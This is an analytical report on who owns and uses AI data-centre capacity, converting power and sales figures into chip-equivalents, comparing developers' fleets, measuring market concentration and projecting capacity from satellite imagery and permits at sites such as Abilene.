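# Who will hold AI data-centre capacity, and what concentrated compute means for power and oversight

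## What AI data-centre capacity is and who can be said to hold it

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of chips designed for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that modern AI models require. The chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Cooling units and rows of backup generators stand outside, usually with a substation that connects the site to the electricity grid. These sites are large enough that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, can locate and measure them from satellite photographs. Epoch estimates that a site costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment it can power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few very large technology companies known as hyperscalers, chiefly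 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, own very few chips and rent nearly all the capacity they need.

"Compute" means both the computing capacity of such chips and the amount of calculation they carry out. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A developer can use its chips for either, but chips that are serving customers are not available for building the next model. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research took the larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs.

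OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion over the same years, and Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute". She also describes a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute. Three annual data points cannot separate the effect of compute on revenue from the effect of revenue on compute.

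### From gigawatts to calculations

The industry usually states capacity as electrical power, and the same chips yield quite different figures depending on how much surrounding equipment the figure includes. The narrowest figure is the thermal design power of the chips alone, roughly the most they can draw continuously. IT power adds the rest of the servers, the network and other computing equipment. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI links these with two formulas:

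IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The factor 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, accounts for 1,275 watts of server power. One hundred thousand H100s therefore need about 145 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 174 to 203 MW of total site power, depending on the PUE. These are peak ratings, and actual consumption varies with the workload.

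Counting chips avoids the question of overheads but treats slow and fast chips alike. Analysts therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations, per second. The H100 reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, so a chip with twice that rating counts as 2 H100e. Product names can also make chip counts misleading. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, combines two B200 processors, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources who write of "50,000 GB200" chips usually mean 50,000 B200s.

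Total FLOP, as opposed to FLOP per second, measures the size of a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100e running at its full rated speed for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the rated speed.

OpenAI's 1.9 GW shows how a power figure can be converted into H100e. Friar does not specify whether she means IT or facility power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% probability to IT power, partly because the industry quotes it more often and partly because facility power would imply surprisingly few chips, just over 1 million H100e. The model assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, to allow for installation. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dividing 1.9 GW by 1.74 million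 gives about 1.1 kilowatts (kW) of IT power per H100e.

A second estimate is based on spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which corresponds to 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time. The power and spending estimates are close for 2025, which is reassuring, but they differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

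The 1.1 kW figure applies only to that fleet at that date, because each generation of chips does more calculation per watt. The table uses Epoch AI's values for IT power and speed, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 1,453 W |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 871 W | 0.66 | about 1,330 W |
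| Nvidia GB200 (per processor) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 830 W |

OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have supported 1.3 million H100e if filled with H100s alone, or 2.3 million with GB200s alone. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the company's power capacity per H100e fell from about 1.9 kW at the end of 2023 to 1.6 kW a year later and 1.1 kW at the end of 2025. Over those two years, its power capacity grew 9.5-fold while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. Applying the 2025 ratio to a data centre planned for 2030 will therefore understate its computing capacity.

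H100e compares chips' rated peak speeds but leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect a cluster's real performance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips above a minimum performance, roughly a quarter of the H100's efficiency, so its totals omit some older hardware. Measuring capacity by power instead of speed also changes each holder's apparent share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

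### Owners, operators and users

Three organisations may have a claim to hold the same chips: the owner, which bought them or is their main proprietor; the operator, which runs the data centre; and the user, which trains or runs its models on the chips, often as a tenant.

Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, is a clear example of rented capacity. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips at the Indiana campus, equal to some 470,000 H100e and drawing over 600 MW of IT power. Amazon owns and operates the campus, and Anthropic uses it, probably exclusively. Epoch AI assigns rented compute to the cloud company when it counts by owner, so the Indiana chips appear in Amazon's total in that count and in Anthropic's when it counts by user. Both attributions are correct, but adding them together would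 count every chip twice.

One company can also own capacity that another operates. Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, and then rents that compute to its own customers. The neocloud runs the machines, while Microsoft's customer decides what they compute. Legal ownership may be even less clear, because joint ventures with outside investors own some data centres that analysts attribute to a single technology company.

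Counting chips by who uses them also requires a rule for those that run a developer's models on another company's cloud. Microsoft's cloud customers can run OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI may be unable to redirect to its own research. Before 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from those services and did not pay for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves the chips out of OpenAI's total. Anthropic records all the revenue from comparable services and pays for the chips, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total. The choice may move either company's figure by 10 to 25%. Excluding such chips makes sense when estimating how large a model a developer could train, but an estimate of how much of the world's compute runs its models should include them.

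When a company contains an AI laboratory, the company's chip holdings can overstate what the laboratory can use. Google, for example, divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its own products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers, including Anthropic, a direct rival of DeepMind.

### Measuring concentration

Two statistics summarise how unevenly companies share a market. One adds up the percentage shares of the largest few, commonly four. The other, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and the US antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

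Suppose five companies each hold 20% of a market. The top four hold 80%, and the HHI is 2,000. In a second market, one company holds 40% and twelve others hold 5% each, so the top four hold 55% and the HHI is 1,900. The second market looks far less concentrated by the top-four share, although its leader's share is twice that of any company in the first. The two HHIs are almost the same because the index squares each company's share, which gives the leader more weight.

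However, calculating the HHI requires every holder's share, which data on AI chips do not provide. Epoch AI classes a significant minority of the world's chips as "Other" and groups all buyers in mainland China together. If "Other" had 20% of the market, it would add 400 points to the index as a single company but only 20 points as twenty companies of equal size. Treating China's buyers as one firm would also overstate concentration.

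Both statistics depend on whether owners' or users' shares are counted. If two cloud companies each owned half of all chips and rented them in equal parts to five developers, the HHI would be 5,000 for owners and 2,000 for users. Both statistics also leave out the terms of a lease, such as how long it runs or whether the owner may take the chips back.

### Why published totals disagree

Calculating a share also requires a total, and published totals for data-centre capacity in 2026 range from 2.3 to 120 GW, mostly because they cover different sets of facilities. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of 120 GW for all the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work. The IEA separately tracks 93 large sites built for AI, whose "inferred potential capacity" had reached 17 GW by September 2026, according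 to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Those sites should reach about 50 GW when complete, so the 50 GW figure includes capacity that has not yet been built.

S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) gives 62 GW for the United States and 34 GW for China, or 96 GW together, again for data centres of every kind. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, 80% of the IEA's total is in China, the United States and the European Union. That share is also 96 GW, even though it includes the European Union. The two counts must therefore have different boundaries, although both cover data centres in general.

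Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, and Europe 2031 gives the same figure for world AI capacity at the start of 2026. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' thermal design power by 2.5 to estimate the power the whole facility needs. Without that multiplier, the chips alone would draw just over 10 GW, the figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Both Epoch AI figures assume full load and include chips that were still on their way to a data centre.

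The lowest total comes from Structure Research, a firm of data-centre analysts. Its July 2026 press release, *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030*, forecasts a 66-fold rise from "roughly 2.3 gigawatts (GW) today".

| Total | Source | What it counts | Area | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 GW | IEA, in Tom's Hardware | All data centres | World | Installed, 2026 |
| 62 GW | S&P Global | All data centres | United States | Installed, March 2026 |
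| 50 GW | IEA, in Asianet Newsable | 93 purpose-built AI sites | World | Planned, on completion |
| About 30 GW | Epoch AI | AI chips, as facility power | World | Sold through 2025 |
| 17 GW | IEA, in Asianet Newsable | The same 93 AI sites | World | Potential capacity, September 2026 |
| Over 10 GW | Epoch AI | AI chips alone, without overheads | World | Sold through 2025 |
| 2.3 GW | Structure Research | "AI-focused" capacity, as IT power | World | "Today", July 2026 |

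The 2.3 GW figure cannot be a correct count of the world's AI capacity in mid-2026. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW half a year earlier, and in a memo to its investors it estimated that Anthropic had another 1.4 GW. Together that makes 3.3 GW, without counting Google, Meta or anyone else. The Anthropic figure is one company's estimate of a competitor, and Epoch AI allows for that with a wide range, but even the low ends of its ranges, 1.4 GW for OpenAI and 1.0 GW for Anthropic, add up to 2.4 GW.

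Different definitions of capacity explain only part of the gap. The product page for Structure Research's *Market Share Report* describes the 2.3 GW as "critical IT capacity", compiled from 14 company trackers and a further 38 neocloud and government-backed operators. Epoch AI's 30 GW is equivalent to about 21 GW of IT power, which is still nine times as much. The page gives neither a base year nor a rule for which capacity qualifies as AI. The 2.3 GW may reflect both an early base year and a narrow rule, since the sites the IEA counts as purpose-built had a little under 2 GW in 2024, but this is a guess and contradicts the word "today".

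Structure Research has also given a much higher figure. Its head of research, Jabez Tan, told a conference in October 2025 that AI-related demand was 13 GW that year, according to Data Center Post's *A Vision for the Next Era of Compute*. Demand is not the same as installed capacity, but that distinction alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold difference. The forecast of 150 GW may still be sound, since it rests on what companies plan to build. The 66-fold increase is not sound, because going from 21 GW of IT power to 150 GW would be about a sevenfold increase.

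## Estimating today's shares by counting chips

Counting chips avoids the question of which buildings to include. Nearly all the processors that train and run large models come from a few designers, and outsiders can use company accounts and public statements to estimate how many each has sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the worldwide total. *AI Chip Owners* divides that total among the companies that control the chips, and *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the capacity available to five large US developers. The ownership figures are based on the sales figures, and the estimates for Google's and Meta's laboratories are based on the ownership figures, so an error in the sales figures affects both.

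### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide roughly two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The company reports its revenue from data-centre computing products every quarter, and in the fiscal year ending in January 2025 it was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales first removes 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024, press reports and analysts suggest $25,000 to $32,000 each, so a billion dollars of sales means 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

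Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the result. He disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two totals nearly agree, but a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Epoch AI's shortfall in Blackwells outweighs its excess of Hoppers. Using Huang's round numbers instead would add about 0.9 million H100e, or 4–5% of the world total. The gap would be smaller if many of the Blackwells were a cheaper, slower version.

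Google's chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), have no market price, because until 2026 Google was their only buyer. Google designs them with Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and perhaps 90% of the custom processor revenue came from Google, which makes Google's share roughly $12 billion. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip by adding up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging and applying Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the latest TPU, the v7, while other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

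Amazon's chips are harder to count from outside. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of its known sites and on analysts' reports. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate in response (*Changelog*, 2026). The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, which was under 4% of the world total but more than two-fifths of the Trainium2 estimate. For Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, the method relies on outside analysts, whose figures for its main chip in 2024 range from 200,000 to 450,000.

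Converted into H100e, these chip counts total about 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's January 2026 total was more than 15 million, probably because it had an earlier cut-off date. Its current estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is close to that, at 16 million. The 20 million total covers chips delivered since 2022, or later for some designers, and does not subtract chips that owners have since retired.

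### What the ranges mean

Epoch AI combines these uncertain inputs using Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input, such as the price of an H100 in 2024, a range of plausible values, weighted by probability. The simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates the resulting chip count, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. For chip sales, these ends are typically about a factor of 1.5 below and above the median.

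Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is clear which company has more chips. If Nvidia sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, and company A bought 20% of them and company B 15%, A's interval would run from 2.0 to 2.8 million and B's from 1.5 to 2.1 million. These intervals overlap, but A has more chips than B in every simulation because both figures are fixed shares of the same total. Epoch AI warns readers who compare owners about this.

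The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty that the modellers assigned to the inputs. Some of those inputs are guesses, and an arithmetic error can shift an estimate without widening its interval.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia sells many of its chips through server manufacturers, so its list of direct customers does not show who ends up owning them. But it tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or a little over 21% of its data-centre sales. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than twice Meta's 224,000, and its figures imply a similar share.

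Analysts had published little about 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted their older estimates of each company's share to fit the companies' spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, its purchases from Nvidia would have fallen as a proportion of its capital expenditure during an AI building boom. Epoch AI considered that unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. It left Microsoft at 21%, put Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and gave Oracle 7 to 8%.

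A share of revenue slightly understates a large buyer's share of chips, because large buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6%.

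The remaining allocations are simpler. Google gets all the TPUs made through 2025, and Amazon gets all the Trainium chips. The figure for xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX has since acquired, comes from the known capacity of its data centres. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes its power capacity, which rose from 360 MW at the end of 2024 to 850 MW a year later. Epoch AI converts this into 781,000 H100e in operation, or 852,000 including chips awaiting installation. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

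### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Some of that rise may be due to gaps in the data, which omit Google's TPUs made before 2023 and Amazon's chips from before 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* notes that TPUs provided around three-quarters of Google's capacity, while the other four companies relied mainly on Nvidia. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, which leaves about 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

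Earlier publications give the five companies a smaller share. Epoch AI once put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Most of the difference comes from double counting. Until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI's ownership data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which added about 1 million H100e to the world total (*Changelog*, 2026). The five companies' 14.2 million H100e is 68% of the old total of 21 million but 71% of the corrected total of 20 million. The ownership methodology also gives a figure of around 60%, but it covers Nvidia chips alone and so leaves out the TPUs and Trainium chips that only hyperscalers own.

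These figures set limits on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for owners, even without every company's share. Google contributes 625 points and Meta about 130. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle add about 400 if they are equal in size, or about 700 if Microsoft is as large as Google. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, with about 4%. If none of the remaining owners has more than that, together they add at most 125 points. The index therefore lies between about 1,150 and 1,600, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. This treats all the world's AI chips as one market. A market limited to chips for rent would exclude Meta and the capacity Google keeps for itself, and could be more concentrated.

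The "Other" category holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity. Epoch AI suggests that most of it may belong to neoclouds, many of which run projects backed by national governments. Epoch AI's charts also place Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e, in this category. Smugglers may have diverted between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI now shows those chips separately.

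The 71% depends on Nvidia's total sales and the hyperscalers' share of them, so who owns the chips in "Other" makes little difference. If the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's capacity were five percentage points lower, their share of the world total would fall by about three points. Leaving out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves makes the estimate too low, although Epoch AI believes these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

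Cloud companies also lead by a broader measure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 58% of all hyperscale data-centre capacity, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm cited in CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half*. That figure includes ordinary cloud computing but leaves out smaller data centres, so it cannot be used to check the companies' share of AI chips.

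### From owners to users

Shares by user are quite different, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI published the medians and intervals below in September 2026. The fourth column divides each median by 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of the chips running at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Share of running chips | Main evidence |
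|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | Power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | Known data centres |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 31% of the 20 million sold and 38% of the 16 million running. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, openly available language models, image and video models, and systems that choose which advertisements and posts to show.

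SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose size the company has described in detail. These two sites held about 554,000 H100e, and rented capacity and smaller sites added perhaps 61,000, for a total of about 615,000. The median in Epoch AI's documentation is slightly higher, at 635,000, because Epoch allows for a one-in-three chance that some of the next phase of Colossus 2 was already running.

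The figure for Anthropic starts from OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips used about 52% of that power. These chips provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest of the fleet, so the fleet averages about 865. Multiplying that average by the model's median power, 1,377 MW, gives 1.19 million H100e. The assumed mix of chips affects the estimate fairly little. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers it only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million.

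Estimating Anthropic's fleet from its spending gives a smaller figure. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, and 42% of OpenAI's chips would be 730,000 H100e. That is probably too low, because Anthropic had an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at two Amazon campuses alone by the end of the year, and it rented Nvidia chips and TPUs as well. The estimate may be low because Anthropic's spending rose late in the year and because Amazon's and Google's own chips cost less to rent than Nvidia's.

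### Internal allocation at Google and Meta

Google does not publish DeepMind's share of its chips. Epoch AI begins with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's models, because business customers reach Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, through the cloud. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

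0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying 46% to the running chips gives DeepMind about 1.58 million H100e. Both percentages are largely guesswork. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's capacity. If half of Google's capacity does serve the cloud business, training would use four-fifths of the rest, leaving little for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini.

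The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, where large AI models choose the posts and advertisements users see. Later that year it began an expensive effort to catch up in frontier AI. Analysts estimate a roughly even split between the two. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, which it calls "vibe-sy", has a median of 52% and an interval from 33% to about 80%.

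These guesses greatly affect the total. If both laboratories were at the low end of their ranges, 32% for DeepMind and 33% for Meta, the five developers would have used 5.3 million H100e, or 33% of running chips. At the high end, 67% and 80%, the five would have used 7.3 million, or 46%.

The order of the top two is also uncertain. In May 2026 Epoch AI put Google's running chips at about 4 million H100e, compared with 3.42 million in the September model. DeepMind's 46% share of the higher figure would be 1.84 million, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. Anthropic's place behind OpenAI is more certain, because OpenAI had raised considerably more money in 2025 and, by its own estimate, has more power capacity than Anthropic.

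### Chips that are not yet running

A chip counts as sold when Nvidia or Broadcom delivers it, often to a server manufacturer, and may not run a model until months later. In early 2025 CoreWeave reported taking about three months to install chips, and by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks. Elsewhere, overheating racks delayed many early Blackwell systems for months after delivery. The sales total excludes chips still in Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

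If deployment lags sales by one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. A two-quarter lag reduces this to 12 million. It would also reduce the five developers' 6.1 million, because Google and Meta would have fewer chips running and therefore fewer for their laboratories. Without that adjustment, the developers' share would be 51%, which seems to contradict Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half. The last column of the table makes the adjustment using Epoch AI's own ranges for the two companies. The total for a half-quarter lag is an interpolation.

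| Lag between sale and use | Running worldwide (million H100e) | Five developers' share, medians unchanged | Share with Google and Meta adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 18 | 34% | 37% |
| One quarter | 16 | 38% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 | 51% | 47% |

After the adjustment, the share stays below half in all three cases, so the lag matters less than it appears to from the unadjusted percentages. It matters about as much as the uncertainty over Google's and Meta's internal allocation.

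The table of users also leaves out the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting them would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. The five developers' share of running chips would then rise from 38% to 41%, or to 44% at most. All of these adjustments could raise the combined share, so it could be slightly more than half, but a share around 40% is more likely.

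The figures for individual developers are also going out of date quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Anthropic has also rented Colossus 1, which the December table lists under SpaceXAI.

### The shift from public to private ownership

Epoch AI's chip data begin in 2022, by which time companies already dominated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to cover about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It includes systems that stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of their time. Companies' share of the combined performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned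 by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership or substantial government funding made up the rest.

The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Over this period, the performance of leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, those rates would multiply the ratio of private to public capacity by about eight, which roughly matches the change in their shares. Public bodies can also rent company systems through the cloud, so they may use a larger share of capacity than they own.

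The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and covers some companies better than others. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so Pilz and colleagues do not calculate shares for individual companies. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share was probably higher than 80%. Separate evidence from Epoch AI supports the finding that companies own most of the capacity. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so public bodies could have owned no more than 22%.

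## Projecting capacity from sites, permits and leases

Chip sales show what companies already hold but give little warning of what they will hold in two years. Buildings give earlier notice because a large AI data centre takes between just over one year and about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Most of what will open in 2027 should therefore have been visible from above by late 2026. This is why analysts forecast capacity one site at a time. They find a campus, estimate how much power its equipment can handle, date each building, work out who will own and use the chips, and allow for delay and cancellation.

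### Finding a site and estimating its power

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers dataset includes its method for projecting capacity. Epoch's researchers first hear of most sites from company announcements, news reports or other databases, and then buy satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon campus in Indiana. The cooling units and generators outside a data centre distinguish it from a warehouse in satellite images.

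Cooling equipment is the best guide to power, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. The site's IT power then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

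The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permit implies 211.7 MW.

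Other sites may not match so closely. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity can be anywhere from half to double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had used those comparisons to tune the model, so they are not an independent test. Epoch AI also calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

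Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, but its standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not work for them.

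Permits fill some of these gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so builders normally need an air-quality permit, which gives the number and size of the generators. Builders often install enough generators to carry the site's full load, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly cover only part of it. Permits also describe buildings before construction starts, when photographs can't show them, although builders may later change their plans.

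### The Abilene campus, building by building

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a well-documented example. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power each building needs, some from companies' reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

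Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW, a figure Crusoe had reported. The ratio of 147 to 103 is 1.43, close to the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for companies other than hyperscalers. Estimating IT power from the chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI thinks the first building holds about 50,000 GB200 processors, which would need 104.5 MW at 2,090 watts each. At 2.53 H100e each, they provide about 127,000 H100e. Eight such buildings come to 824 MW and just over 1 million H100e.

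The table gives the date on which Epoch AI thinks each building began operating.

| Buildings | Estimated opening | Total IT power | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live; finished exterior |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing; satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 412 MW | Finished exteriors in March; Oracle's statement in April |
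| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | Comparison with the progress of Building 3 |

A building can look finished before it is running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March, but few cars were parked outside. On 22 April Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which matched the first two buildings alone, so Epoch AI allowed another month for buildings 3 and 4.

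The date for the last two buildings is less well supported. Epoch AI judged that Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025. It estimated that Building 8 would be ready in early November because Building 3 had needed seven more months. But in Epoch AI's own timeline, Building 3 opens in late May, eight months after the September image, which would move Building 8 to late November. Epoch AI lists all 824 MW as current capacity, while Oracle had confirmed 618 MW and had given no date for the rest.

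A data centre's planned tenant can change during construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft made a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW site. The eight existing buildings need about 1.2 GW in total, so Microsoft's site is about as large as the expansion OpenAI gave up. A forecast based on OpenAI's expansion plan would have been nearly right about total power at Abilene but 900 MW too high for OpenAI's capacity there.

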